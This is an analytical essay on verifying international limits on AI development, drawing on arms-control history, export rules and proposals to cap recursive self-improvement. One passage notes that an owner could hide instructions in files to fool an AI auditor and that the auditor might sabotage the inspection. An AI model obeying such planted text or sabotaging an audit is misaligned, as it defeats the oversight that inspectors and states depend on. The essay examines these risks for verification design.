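A prototype now exists of the idea that Hendrycks and colleagues called speculative. In *Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026), a language model acts as an auditor inside a sealed part of a computer, where it can read the owner's files. An outside party sends it questions, and a filter lets only four answers out: true, false, unsure or error. Each answer therefore carries at most two bits of information, and a session of 40 questions reveals at most about 80 bits, which is too little to reconstruct a 256-bit encryption key, let alone a model. The auditor also writes a full account of its reasoning, but encrypts it so that only the owner can open it, for instance to contest a finding in court.

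Rowstron tested the prototype on 21 published computer-science papers and their accompanying code, treating the code as secret. Given the right paper, the system mostly reported that the code implemented it, and the few surprising answers seemed correct when a human checked them. These audits took about 20 to 85 minutes each. When given a wrong paper, chosen at random, the system always reported a mismatch. A comparable task in arms control would be to check whether a company's training code matches its declaration.

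Rival states would need stronger protection than the prototype provides. Rowstron only simulated the sealed hardware, and the auditor sent what it read to a commercial model, Google's Gemini. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from MIRI, Cankaya doubts that hostile governments will ever trust the same complex chips. In Cankaya's design, simple devices on a data center's network cables convert the traffic into hashes, short codes from which nobody can recover the original data. The other side receives only the hashes and later picks some at random. The owner then has to produce the data behind them inside an isolated system in the same building. Altered data would give a different hash. At least three sets of computers, one trusted by the owner, one by the other side and one by a third party, then repeat the computation and examine the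 data, and a verdict leaves the building only if they agree.

The owner could still try to fool the AI, for example by hiding instructions in the files. Rowstron sees no way to keep such text out without making the audits worse, and relies on a signed record that would preserve evidence of the attempt. Scher adds that outsiders would have to confirm that the right review took place every time and that the reviewing AI did not sabotage the inspection. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* treats the approach as dependent on AI systems being competent, trustworthy and hard to manipulate. Engineers can work on all of these problems, and more capable AI will probably help with some.

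Judging whether a project meets the definition of a forbidden one is more subjective than checking whether code implements a paper. Rowstron also asked more subjective questions, such as whether an average programmer would consider the code good enough for production. Of the 63 answers to such questions, 18 changed between the rounds with the right and the wrong papers, although the code was the same in both. The answers that changed seem to have been borderline cases. "Is the company training this model in order to automate AI research?" is also subjective, and it is harder to answer from the code than a question about code quality, because the company's purpose is not a property of the code.

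Nuclear researchers have built devices to protect the same kind of secret. Cankaya cites two, CIVET and TRIS, that take radiation measurements from a warhead and analyse them in isolation. CIVET shows inspectors only a pass or a fail. Such a device can work because both sides agree beforehand which measurements count as a pass. They could similarly agree on a list of approved AI models, and Cankaya regards checking a model against such a list as unambiguous. Deciding whether a new model belongs on the list takes judgement, and the draft says that the intended purpose of a computation can be "hard to define programmatically". An AI inspector that Hausenloy and Li built from Anthropic's Claude judges whether a job is training or inference and how large the model is, but not what the model is for.

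An AI inspector that reads every file will notice clues that human inspectors would miss, which may raise the likelihood ratio somewhat. But it can't find a difference between two identical runs, and it still needs somebody to say which differences matter. Hendrycks and colleagues illustrate an intelligence recursion with 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. An AI inspector could look for that in the commands that running agents receive, but would not find it in the training run that produced those agents.

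For the run itself, drafters would have to choose criteria that inspectors can check against the evidence. Scher leaves open which research an agreement should prohibit, but gives examples of what an AI could check, such as whether the code contains a new training method or whether more than 5% of the data is code. Drafters could add a list of forbidden practice tasks. An AI could check each of these without revealing the company's secrets, but the company could pass every check while intending to automate its research.

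## How arms control has dealt with technology that serves peace and war

Diplomats have often had to write rules for technology whose purpose inspectors cannot see. A reactor can supply electricity or bomb material, and a rocket that launches satellites can also carry a warhead. Some treaties on such technology have lasted for decades, while other negotiations produced nothing. The treaties that lasted mostly gave inspectors something to count or measure, so they did not have to determine intent.

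### What inspectors need to see and what states will show

In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe ask why states limit some dual-use technologies but not others. Almost every technology has both military and civilian uses, so dual use alone can't explain the difference. They start from a trade-off in every verified agreement. Inspectors must learn enough to detect a violation, but no state will let them learn so much that its other forces or its industries become vulnerable. If no level of inspection meets both conditions, states won't reach an agreement.

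How much inspectors need to learn depends on what Vaynman and Volpe call distinguishability, the ease of telling military from civilian activity. A battleship has heavy armour and large guns that a cargo ship doesn't need, so an observer can identify it from a distance, but many military drones look just like civilian ones. Vaynman and Volpe also consider whether military and civilian versions go through different stages of development, whether their owners deploy them differently, and how quickly someone could convert one into the other.

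Inspectors would learn more by accident about a technology with high integration, meaning one that the armed forces and the economy use widely. Nuclear plants are separate from most other activity, so an inspector in one learns little about the country's tanks or aircraft. An inspector in a drone factory might discover the design of a valuable commercial power system, a weakness in other military drones, or the number of drones the country could build in a war.

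### The record of 24 weapons technologies

Vaynman and Volpe scored 24 technologies as high or low on both properties and examined how attempts to limit them turned out. Some technologies changed category over time, so the study covers 29 episodes.

| Military and civilian uses | Spread of the technology | Episodes | Examples | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Narrow | 2 | Long-range rockets since 1970 | Agreements with various kinds of monitoring |
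| Hard to tell apart | Narrow | 6 | Nuclear and chemical technology | Three agreements, two of them with intrusive inspections; three cases without agreement |
| Easy to tell apart | Wide | 16 | Warships, aircraft, artillery | Agreements that states checked from a distance or through restricted inspections, and a few that victors imposed on defeated countries |
| Hard to tell apart | Wide | 5 | Cyber weapons, recent drones, satellites since 1970 | No agreements, except a ban on biological weapons without verification |

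They call the combination in the last row a "dead zone" for arms control. In that case, inspectors would need to see a great deal, and states would have the most to lose by showing it.

Soviet space rockets and missiles became easier to tell apart over time. In the early 1960s the Soviet space programme and missile force used the same boosters and launch sites. When the superpowers discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles in 1964, the Americans wanted to inspect both space and missile sites, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s the Soviet Union was launching spacecraft on larger rockets from well-known sites and keeping its missiles in hardened underground silos. American intelligence could now tell the two apart, and the United States stopped demanding inspections. Better spy satellites helped, but Vaynman and Volpe argue that the change in the rockets had its own effect.

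Military and civilian satellites became harder to tell apart over time. Early military and scientific satellites differed so much that the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which banned nuclear weapons in orbit, had no verification provisions. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft could approach a satellite to repair it or to sabotage it. In talks on banning anti-satellite weapons, the Soviets repeatedly asked to include the American Space Shuttle, which the Americans regarded as civilian. Three rounds of talks between 1978 and 1989 failed. In 1984, the Reagan administration told Congress that many spacecraft built for other missions could attack satellites, and that inspections thorough enough to check them would reveal too much about American forces and industry.

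### How strong the evidence is, and how far it applies to AI

Vaynman and Volpe rate 23 of the 29 episodes as strongly supporting the theory, one as moderately supporting it, five as neutral and none as contradicting it. However, they devised the two properties, scored the technologies and judged the outcomes themselves, although they published their criteria and case studies. They also graded each property on only two levels, so borderline technologies could fall into either category.

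Vaynman and Volpe give chemical technology and modern biotechnology the same scores. Both have narrow military use and wide civilian use, and in both the two uses are hard to tell apart. Yet they group chemical technology with nuclear technology, where they expect intrusive inspections, and put biotechnology in the "dead zone", where they expect arms control to fail. Both placements match what happened, but nobody could have predicted the difference from the scores. They also count motor vehicles as strong support for their theory because states never agreed to limit them, but their dataset lists no attempt to do so, perhaps because no government wanted to.

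AI is not one of the 24 technologies Vaynman and Volpe studied. They left out anything that only enables or improves weapons, such as microprocessors and electricity, partly because states gain little from agreeing to limit such things. They describe AI as an enabling technology too, so they are extrapolating from weapons when they write about it.

They expect military AI to look like civilian AI, with any sign of its intended use hidden in the code. Inspectors would need access to the inner workings of the systems, and states would refuse because the same algorithms might reveal secrets about other forces and products. They call these obstacles to controlling AI insurmountable and suggest that states instead regulate behaviour whose effects others can observe. They acknowledge that states could then respond only after the damage was done, which may be too late for a state that fears a rival's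 permanent lead. CISAC's *Dual Use Deception* (2024), a summary of a talk they gave at Stanford University, also places general AI models in the dead zone for arms control and suggests concentrating on the weapons that contain AI, which states have a better chance of controlling.

Vaynman and Volpe hold the quality of monitoring constant to isolate the effect of the technology, so new monitoring methods could change their result. Rowstron's AI auditor, for example, is meant to let inspectors detect more while the owner discloses less. It would ease the fear of espionage but do much less to distinguish training runs by purpose.

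### Chemical weapons: a ban on purpose, inspections of quantity

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 defines chemical weapons by their intended purpose. Under the definitions published by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), a toxic chemical is a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and holds types and quantities consistent with that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, protection against chemical weapons, and law enforcement. The definition covers poisons that do not exist yet, and it allows waterworks to use chlorine.

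Inspectors could not feasibly establish intention at every chemical plant, so the OPCW works from three lists of chemicals, called schedules, each with its own set of quantities. Schedule 1 contains nerve agents and other substances with few peaceful uses. A state may hold no more than one tonne of them in total, for research, medicine or protection. It must make most of this in a single small facility, where no reaction vessel may hold more than 100 litres, so that the plant cannot be secretly converted into a weapons factory.

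Schedule 2 chemicals have more civilian uses. A site has to declare its work with them if the amount exceeds 1 kilogram, 100 kilograms or 1 tonne a year, depending on the chemical, and it can be inspected at ten times that amount. For Schedule 3 chemicals, which industry makes in bulk, the thresholds are 30 tonnes for a declaration and 200 tonnes for inspection. Even sites that make large amounts of unlisted organic chemicals have to declare themselves.

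Companies must also declare what their Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals are for, but inspectors check this indirectly. They take samples to check that no undeclared listed chemicals are present, compare production with the declared figures, and at Schedule 2 plants examine records for signs that some of the chemical has been diverted. A plant that declares a pesticide ingredient but produces five times as much as its customers buy would have to explain the excess.

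The convention also limits what inspectors can learn. A routine inspection lasts at most 24 hours at a Schedule 3 plant and 96 hours at a Schedule 2 plant, unless both sides agree to extend it. For Schedule 3 plants and plants that make unlisted chemicals, a state receives at most three inspections a year plus 5% of its declared sites, up to a total of 20. A country with 200 such sites would have at most 13 inspections a year, so each site would be inspected about once every 15 years on average. According to Vaynman and Volpe, chemical companies pressed for limits on inspection to protect their trade secrets.

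Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have destroyed all the stockpiles they declared, with the United States finishing last in 2023. The worst violations have involved unlisted chemicals or undeclared stocks. Syria joined in 2013, and investigators from the UN and the OPCW later concluded that its forces had dropped chlorine on populated areas. Chlorine is not on the convention's schedules, its lists of controlled chemicals, and counting stocks of it would have revealed nothing because every country has plenty. The Novichok nerve agent used in the 2018 attack in the English city of Salisbury belonged to a family of poisons that members added to Schedule 1 only the following year. Both chemicals still counted as weapons because the convention defines weapons by purpose, but the evidence of that purpose came only after people had been harmed.

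### Nuclear safeguards: accounting for material

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise not to build any. They may still enrich uranium and separate plutonium, the hardest steps toward a bomb. Vaynman and Volpe quote an American intelligence estimate from 1963 that described the early stages of a plutonium weapons programme as "scarcely distinguishable from a purely peaceful program". A treaty that required the IAEA to distinguish weapons programmes from peaceful ones by purpose would have been unworkable.

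The agency counts the material instead. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, describes how each facility submits an itemized list of its nuclear material, with the type, quantity, form and location. The agency compares the lists with reported changes and with what its inspectors find. The basic calculation is the one a shopkeeper uses for stock:

unaccounted material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

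Suppose a facility starts the year with 120 kilograms of plutonium, receives 400 and ships 390. It should have 130 kilograms left. If inspectors measure 124, 6 kilograms are unaccounted for. Someone may have diverted them, they may be stuck in the pipes, or the measurements may be slightly off. The calculation can't show which, but the operator has to account for a definite amount. Inspectors can compare that amount with the 8 kilograms that the IAEA treats as significant, without having to prove what the government intended.

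Material accounting becomes less effective as plants grow. If measurements are uncertain by 1%, a plant that handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year could lose 80 kilograms, ten times the significant quantity, within the margin of error. The IAEA therefore uses seals and cameras as well as accounting.

States accepted this much intrusion partly because nuclear technology has so few other uses. In 1967 West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would send inspectors to steal nuclear industrial secrets. Vaynman and Volpe found no sign that the officials worried about anything beyond the civil nuclear programme. The officials also saw an advantage in showing Moscow that West Germany was not building a bomb, because this would give the Soviets less reason to attack.

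Accounting has worked best on material that inspectors already know about. In 1992, inspectors found that North Korea's plutonium declaration did not match the samples they had taken. North Korea refused the access they needed to resolve the discrepancy, and tested a bomb in 2006. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme in the 1980s while inspectors were visiting its declared sites, and they discovered its extent only after the 1991 Gulf War.

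An accurate count can also fail to settle a dispute over purpose. In June 2025 the IAEA estimated that Iran had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, which needs little further enrichment to reach weapons grade. Iran maintained that its programme was peaceful, but Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites that month.

### Peaceful nuclear explosions: the same limit for both uses

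Engineers once hoped to dig canals and harbours with nuclear explosives, and the Soviet Union set off more than a hundred nuclear explosions for civilian purposes. In May 1974 India called its first nuclear test a peaceful explosion, but more than twenty years later a leader of the project said it had been a bomb.

Two months after the Indian test, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground weapons tests to 150 kilotons, but the treaty did not cover explosions for peaceful purposes. Either government could have tested a much larger warhead and called it excavation. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty on Underground Nuclear Explosions for Peaceful Purposes* (1976), there is "no essential distinction" between the technology of nuclear weapons and that of peaceful nuclear explosives, so examining the device would not have shown which kind it was.

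The Ford Library's *Treaties on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests* explains that the second treaty limited any single peaceful explosion to 150 kilotons, the same as a weapons test. This closed the gap, because neither side could justify a larger single explosion by calling it peaceful. The negotiators separated the two categories by location, counting any underground nuclear explosion outside the weapons test sites as peaceful. Neither side could test a new explosive as a peaceful explosion, because an agreed statement confined such development work to the test sites.

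Inspectors then had to measure the size of an explosion. Under the protocol that came into force with the treaty in 1990, they could calculate the yield by placing sensors in the ground near the explosive and recording how fast the shock wave travelled through the rock. The other side was entitled to 180 days' notice before anyone put in place an explosive with a yield above 35 kilotons. The treaty also allowed groups of charges to be fired together, as canal builders might want, up to a total of 1,500 kilotons. A group above 150 kilotons was legal only if inspectors could identify and measure every charge in it.

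These arrangements were barely tested in practice. The Soviet Union carried out its last peaceful explosion in 1988, two years before the treaty came into force, and the United States had given up its programme in the 1970s. NTI's *PNE Treaty* reports that nobody has found peaceful benefits large enough to outweigh the drawbacks. Both countries therefore gave up little by accepting the equal limit.

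### Bombers and tankers: visible differences

President Carter and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed SALT II, a treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, in June 1979. It capped each country's long-range missile launchers and heavy bombers at a combined 2,400, falling to 2,250. The Soviet Union also had 31 Myasishchev tankers, which refuelled other aircraft in flight and were the same type of aircraft as one of its heavy bombers. The Americans could not be sure that the tankers would never be converted into bombers.

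The *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (1979), in the Federation of American Scientists' copy, required "functionally related observable differences". An aircraft of a bomber type did not count toward the limit if it had features, visible to satellites or other remote sensors, which indicated that it could not do a heavy bomber's job. The Soviet Union undertook to give all 31 of its bomber-type tankers such features. The lack of a bomb bay would be convincing, because restoring one takes time and a satellite may notice the work, whereas a written promise or a coat of paint would not have been enough.

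The negotiators were less strict in two cases. They accepted any external difference as a way to tell heavy bombers already in service that were equipped for long-range cruise missiles from those that were not. The US Air Force added a rounded fairing where the wing joined the fuselage on its B-52Gs with cruise missiles, purely so that the Soviets could recognize them. The two governments simply agreed that the Tupolev-142, a submarine hunter closely related to a Soviet heavy bomber, was a different type of aircraft.

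None of these solutions suited the Soviet Backfire bomber. It could fly missions at several ranges, so whether it counted as a heavy bomber depended partly on how the Soviet Union meant to use it. *The Soviet Backfire Bomber*, a 1978 Heritage Foundation advocacy paper, called the plane a major advance in Soviet military capability. The treaty left the bomber out, and Brezhnev gave Carter a written statement that the Soviet Union did not intend to give it intercontinental range. The statement did not satisfy American opponents of the treaty.

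Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union ratified SALT II, but according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, both observed its terms until 1986. That November, the United States exceeded one of the treaty's limits by deploying its 131st B-52 fitted for cruise missiles. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Breaks SALT II Limit, Deploys 131st Nuclear B-52* (1986) reported that the aircraft flew with the equipment to launch missiles but no missiles, and that Soviet satellites could presumably have seen it days earlier. The breach was obvious to both sides because the limit applied to equipment, regardless of how the crew planned to use it.

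Inspectors can sometimes use a measuring instrument to tell apart two weapons that look identical from outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) gives the example of two Soviet missiles, the SS-20, which a 1987 treaty banned, and the SS-25, which it allowed. Their warheads differed, and inspectors could distinguish the missiles with a detector that measured the neutrons coming through the casing.

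### Iran: a list of activities and a change of wording

In the 2015 nuclear agreement, Iran and six world powers tried to restrict work on a bomb before it involved any nuclear material. Section T of an annex listed four kinds of work: computer simulations of nuclear explosive devices, systems that set off explosives at many points at once, certain high-speed and X-ray cameras for studying explosions, and neutron sources driven by explosives. Researchers who study ordinary explosives also use some of this equipment, so Iran could ask the commission that oversaw the agreement to approve detonation systems and cameras for non-nuclear purposes, under monitoring.

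The list was specific, but the negotiators did not say how anyone would check it. Section T contained no commitment to declarations or access for inspectors, which Iran had accepted elsewhere in the agreement. In September 2017 Yukiya Amano, then head of the IAEA, said publicly that the agency's tools in this area were limited. Russia held that verifying Section T was not the agency's job, and other governments disagreed. The agency later listed the section among the commitments it was monitoring, though the text still gave it no procedure for doing so. Simulations of a bomb are also much harder to find than a hall full of centrifuges, because they can run on an ordinary computer in any office.

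The powers also disagreed with Iran over its missiles because of a change in the wording of UN Security Council resolutions. In Resolution 1929, from 2010, the Council prohibited Iranian activity related to ballistic missiles "capable of delivering" nuclear weapons. In Resolution 2231, which endorsed the 2015 agreement, it called on Iran to refrain from activity related to ballistic missiles "designed to be capable of" delivering them.

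Capability is largely a matter of engineering. A common benchmark, set by a group of states that coordinate missile export controls, is the ability to carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. Foreign observers can estimate both numbers from a missile's size and flight. When Iran kept testing missiles above the benchmark, the United States, Britain, France and Germany objected that these were inherently able to carry nuclear weapons. Iran replied that it had designed them only for conventional warheads, and Russia agreed. The governments could agree on every measurement of a launch and still disagree about whether it was consistent with the resolution. A missile designed for conventional warheads would have flown much like one designed for nuclear warheads of the same weight, so the tests provided little evidence for either claim.

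Besides adding the reference to design, the Security Council had made a second concession by replacing a prohibition with a request, so Iran could argue that it was under no obligation in any case. The Council never settled the dispute, and the missile provision lapsed in October 2023. In September 2025 Britain, France and Germany brought back the older UN resolutions, including the 2010 wording. Iran, Russia and China do not accept that those resolutions are in force again.

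### Which methods carry over to AI training

Nuclear accounting has the closest counterpart in AI. Krawec proposes hardware inventories, in which companies would give an international authority a confidential list of the chips and other equipment in each data center. Krawec considers this hardly feasible for now, because no authority has the power to demand such lists. Once inspectors knew the number of chips, they could also account for computing time. A data center with 20,000 chips has 14.4 million chip-hours available in 30 days. If declared work used 13.7 million and the chips stood idle for 0.5 million, 0.2 million would be unaccounted for, equal to about 280 chips working all month. The company would have to explain the gap, as a nuclear operator has to explain a gap in its material accounts.

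The comparison with nuclear material fails for what the chips produce. Inspectors can weigh a stock of plutonium again next year, but they can't measure last month's computing again, so they depend on records made at the time. A finished model is a file that its owner can copy without reducing the original, so accounting for models as inspectors account for plutonium would not reveal a missing one.

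The treaty on peaceful explosions set an equal limit for both uses, and a similar rule would be simple to write for AI. Drafters could cap the size of every training run, and a company that trains one model for customers and researchers would not have to say which of them the run was for. But the superpowers gave up little when they limited nuclear excavation, whereas a cap low enough to prevent automated AI research might also prevent products that many people use and pay for.

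A treaty on AI training could partly copy the chemical convention's combination of a broad definition and a specific list. It could forbid training for a dangerous purpose and have inspectors look only for listed items, such as practice tasks in AI research. These tasks would be harder to identify than listed chemicals, which a laboratory can recognise by their molecular structure. A developer could rewrite a task in thousands of ways or describe it as ordinary programming. Schedule 1 also works because hardly anyone has a peaceful use for large amounts of nerve agent, whereas most of what goes into an automated researcher also goes into a coding assistant. The ban on training for a dangerous purpose might still be useful after the fact, if a whistleblower or a leaked plan revealed what a company had been doing.

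Section T resembles a list of forbidden AI activities, such as running thousands of agents on AI research. Its history suggests that the right to inspect belongs in the same paragraph as the prohibition.

Some AI models have functional differences of the kind SALT II required. A model trained only on weather records cannot do the forbidden job, much like a tanker without a bomb bay, but inspectors would have to examine its training data because satellites cannot see it. A general model that writes good code has no such functional difference. Data centers can also differ in function. Large training runs need very fast connections between chips, so a site with slow connections would be poorly suited to them but could still serve customers. It could also run finished models that do AI research, and the slow connections would not help inspectors rule that out.

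Fujimoto and Benz observe that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements, which independent experts can check against objective standards, and that nothing similar can detect in advance whether an AI system will cause harm. Inspectors can measure the amount of computation, because chips and electricity are physical, but they can't measure its purpose this way. The neutron detector could tell the banned missile from the permitted one because they carried different warheads, and a general model in pretraining contains nothing equivalent to the warhead.

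## Rules on purpose and rules on activity

No instrument can measure the purpose of a training run, but courts regularly establish people's purposes, mostly from documents and witnesses. The United States already has a rule about the purpose of AI training that relies on this kind of evidence and applies to the companies that supply the chips.

### What a chip seller has to know

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, decides which exports need a licence. Some products need one because they are on a list. Under the agency's "catch-all" controls, a product can also need one because the seller knows that somebody will use it for a forbidden purpose. BIS (2025) explained in a May policy statement that, under these controls, a seller of advanced chips for training AI models may need a licence if it knows that the models will serve military intelligence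 or weapons of mass destruction.

In the typical case, a company sells chips to a cloud provider, which rents out computing power, knowing that the provider will use them to train models for a client based in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The statement also covers a provider that already owns the chips and starts using them for such a client, and Americans who work on the training or otherwise support it.

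Under the export regulations, "knowledge" includes being aware of a high probability that something is true, and the authorities can infer this awareness from a person's deliberate avoidance of the facts. BIS warns sellers not to "self-blind".

Suppose a Japanese cloud provider orders 2,000 chips to train a model for a Chinese client. If the client is an online retailer and nothing points to a military customer, the seller lacks the knowledge that the statement requires. If one of the seller's engineers then learns that an intelligence agency has ordered the finished model, the seller has that knowledge. It doesn't matter that the retailer may also use the model to answer a million shoppers, because the test is whether the model will have a forbidden use.

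The company with the two-use data center could truthfully say that it was training its model for customers. Treaty drafters could remove that excuse by copying the American wording: *No party shall train a model knowing that it will be used to automate AI research.* But this would forbid most of the leading commercial models, which a purpose rule is supposed to allow, because any company that trains a strong coding model knows that its own researchers will use it. The American wording works for military intelligence because most models never have a military intelligence customer.

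### Warning signs and proof of intent

The export regulations list red flags that should make a seller ask questions. A customer may be reluctant to say what a product is for, or turn down the usual installation and training. The product may not suit the buyer's business, as when a small bakery orders several sophisticated lasers. In May 2025, BIS added guidance on AI chips. The law firm Miller & Chevalier describes it as red flags and recommended checks to keep chips from reaching China through other buyers. *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, says the guidance documents are not regulations but raise the standard for what a seller ought to find out.

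Almost all of these signs concern the buyer. They can appear before any training starts, and a seller can notice them without seeing any code. They would not help distinguish between two training runs ordered by the same respectable company.

If a case comes to court, prosecutors can look for evidence of purpose in what people wrote and said. They can demand emails, contracts and internal plans, search offices, question employees under oath, and offer a junior manager leniency for testifying against a senior one. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt that the violation was wilful, while civil penalties need less. Documents and testimony can be much stronger evidence than anything in the data mix. A memo in which the chief executive tells the board that the next model is meant to replace the research staff might well be 171 times as likely in a forbidden project as in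 a commercial one, which would raise a 10% suspicion to 95%.

Inspectors from a rival state can rarely get such a memo. They can't search an office or punish a witness for lying, so they depend on the host government to do these things for them, and that government may have ordered the treaty violation itself. Engineers who talk to foreign inspectors may fear for their jobs or their freedom, and managers who expect inspectors to read their mail can give instructions orally.

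Even a formal right to question people may achieve little. In Resolution 1441 of November 2002, the UN Security Council gave weapons inspectors in Iraq the right to interview anyone in private. The following January the chief inspector, Hans Blix, told the Council that everyone his team had asked to interview in Baghdad would speak only at the government's monitoring office or with an Iraqi official present.

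The United States does not always wait for proof either. According to the policy statement, BIS may put a foreign company on its Entity List for training models that could support the forbidden uses, even if the company has violated no regulation. Listing restricts the company's access to American products. A government can accept weaker evidence when a mistake would cut a foreign company off from its supplier than when it would lead to an attack on a data center.

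### How Washington added a rule on customers and quantities

Until recently, a Chinese company that could not buy advanced American chips could often rent them abroad. BIS had advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Whether the catch-all controls applied to such rentals depended on what someone knew about the model's use.

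In November 2026 the government added a licence requirement that applies regardless of the model's use. It covers chips that will go into a data center supplying "significant" computing power to companies based, or with an ultimate parent based, in China, another embargoed country or Macau. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance. That measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, rates about 15,800, so about 760 of them reach the threshold.

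The seller must still have "knowledge", but now of where the customer is headquartered and how much computing is involved, which company registers and contracts can show. An operator can't stay below the threshold by splitting a customer's work between two sites, because the rule counts data centers together if they work as one over a network. The rule also applies when an operator later switches chips to a restricted customer. BIS (2026) says in its press release that the rule is meant to prevent companies from using data centers in third countries to get around the controls on shipping chips.

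The new test otherwise avoids questions about purpose, but an exemption depends on it. According to BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), customers do not count toward the requirement if they use the chips for commercial recommender systems, the programs that shops and social networks use to suggest products or posts. A Chinese retailer could therefore rent 5,000 chips for its recommendations without counting toward the requirement. If it trained a language model on them at weekends, the operator would have to notice the change in use.

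BIS does not mention the 2025 statement in its summary of the new rule. The statement only interprets the older catch-all controls, which do not depend on it. The conditions for licensed chip sales to China, set out in the Federal Register in January 2026, also include controls on use. The Chinese recipient must screen its remote users to keep out prohibited parties, so the check depends partly on the diligence of the company that American officials are worried about.

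### Calls to limit recursive self-improvement

Most limits proposed in 2026 concern what companies do with finished models. In September, during the UN General Assembly, AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) urged governments to limit recursive self-improvement until it can be done safely. It objects that companies now set, measure and judge their own limits, and calls for a common threshold that independent experts would verify. Four days later Brakel (2026), in *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self improvement*, repeated a similar call by Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief. Brakel, who directs policy at the Future of Life Institute, also wants countries to invest in hardware that could verify an agreement between the United States and China. Neither text specifies where the limit should be.

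Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September 2026 that companies had to slow the improvement of their models so that safety work could keep up. In November, his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* outlined a law for leading AI companies, with a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement as one of its five principles.

Amodei treats recursive self-improvement as a range of activities. At one end, AI writes code to filter training data or speeds up the arithmetic on a company's chips, as it has for years. At the other end, a model builds its successor, which builds the next, without human involvement or understanding. Amodei says AI cannot do this yet but may be able to soon, and wants a principled line somewhere between these two ends.

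### What inspectors would watch

An activity rule doesn't depend on what anyone intended. Suppose 3,000 agents in a data center are rewriting training code and starting experiments. They are doing AI research, whether the company trained the model for that or only discovered later that it was good at it. Inspectors would look at which jobs the agents are running, how much computing power they use, which files they can change, and who approves the results.

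The sample activity rule allows 1,000 agents at a time. At OpenAI's ratio of 3.1 eight-hour agent workdays to every human workday, a company with 1,000 researchers would reach

1,000 × 3.1 × 8 = 24,800 agent-hours a day

or about 1,030 agents working around the clock. If all of them were working on AI models, the company would already be slightly over the limit, although people still direct the research. A limit of 100,000 agents would leave today's practice alone but might also allow a fully automated laboratory.

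Counting agents is also crude, because one agent can start twenty helpers, and an agent on faster chips may do ten times as much in an hour as one on slower chips. Chip-hours are a better unit because inspectors can compare them with the data center's total. A 5% limit on internal research agents would allow 720,000 chip-hours in 30 days at the 20,000-chip data center from the accounting example. The company might try to hide additional agents among its customers' agents. Inspectors could compare each account with payments and contracts, and would have to watch for subsidiaries posing as customers.

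Inspectors cannot tell from computing use alone whether an agent is redesigning a model or repairing the payroll system. Access permissions are more informative. An agent has what it needs to develop models if it can read the training code, change it and start a large run, but not if it can reach only the payroll files. A company's own security staff need records of such permissions anyway. Some work would still be hard to classify, since a program that cuts the cost of serving customers can also cut the cost of experiments, and an agent may write it for both reasons.

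Human approvals help distinguish assistance from full automation. A rule might require a named employee to approve every experiment above a certain size and every change to the training code. Inspectors could count the approvals and measure how long each took. A person who approves 400 changes in an hour has probably not understood them. Anthropic now merges much more code each day, so its reviewers may have far less time for each line. Approval records can therefore prove that a human was absent, but they are weaker evidence that a human was in control.

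### Waiting before a new model helps build the next

Amodei proposes limiting when agents may start work, rather than how many there may be. Lifland (2026) quotes the proposal in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. A company that develops a model with significantly greater capabilities would have to wait, "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially", before using it to improve future models. A government agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

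In what it calls an experiment, Anthropic has committed not to use any model that advances the frontier for "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models" during the first 14 days after training it (quoted in Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself* (2026) reports that Anthropic may lengthen the period, and attributes the gap between 14 and 60 days to competition and pressure from investors.

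A waiting period is simpler to check than a limit on quantity. Inspectors need the date training ended and a record of who used the new model in the following days. A single clear case of a research agent in that record would be a violation.

The wording still leaves room for argument. "Aimed at" refers to purpose, and while Anthropic may use the new model for safety research during the 14 days, a better method of training a model to follow instructions can make that model both safer and more capable. It is also unclear when training ends, because a company can save intermediate versions, put one to work and continue training. Under Amodei's proposed law, somebody must also decide whether the new model is "significantly" more capable than the last. A company could avoid the wait by making a series of small upgrades, none of which is significant alone.

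A simple calculation gives an idea of how much time a wait gains. Let W be the length of the wait and s the speed of research with the new model relative to the old one. During the wait, researchers use the old model and complete work that would have taken only W/s days with the new one. The time lost is therefore

W − W/s = W × (1 − 1/s)

A 60-day wait delays a company's research by 10 days if the new model makes research 20% faster, and by 30 days if it doubles the speed. The delay is therefore longest when the new model is a big improvement, which is also when a rival would be most alarmed.

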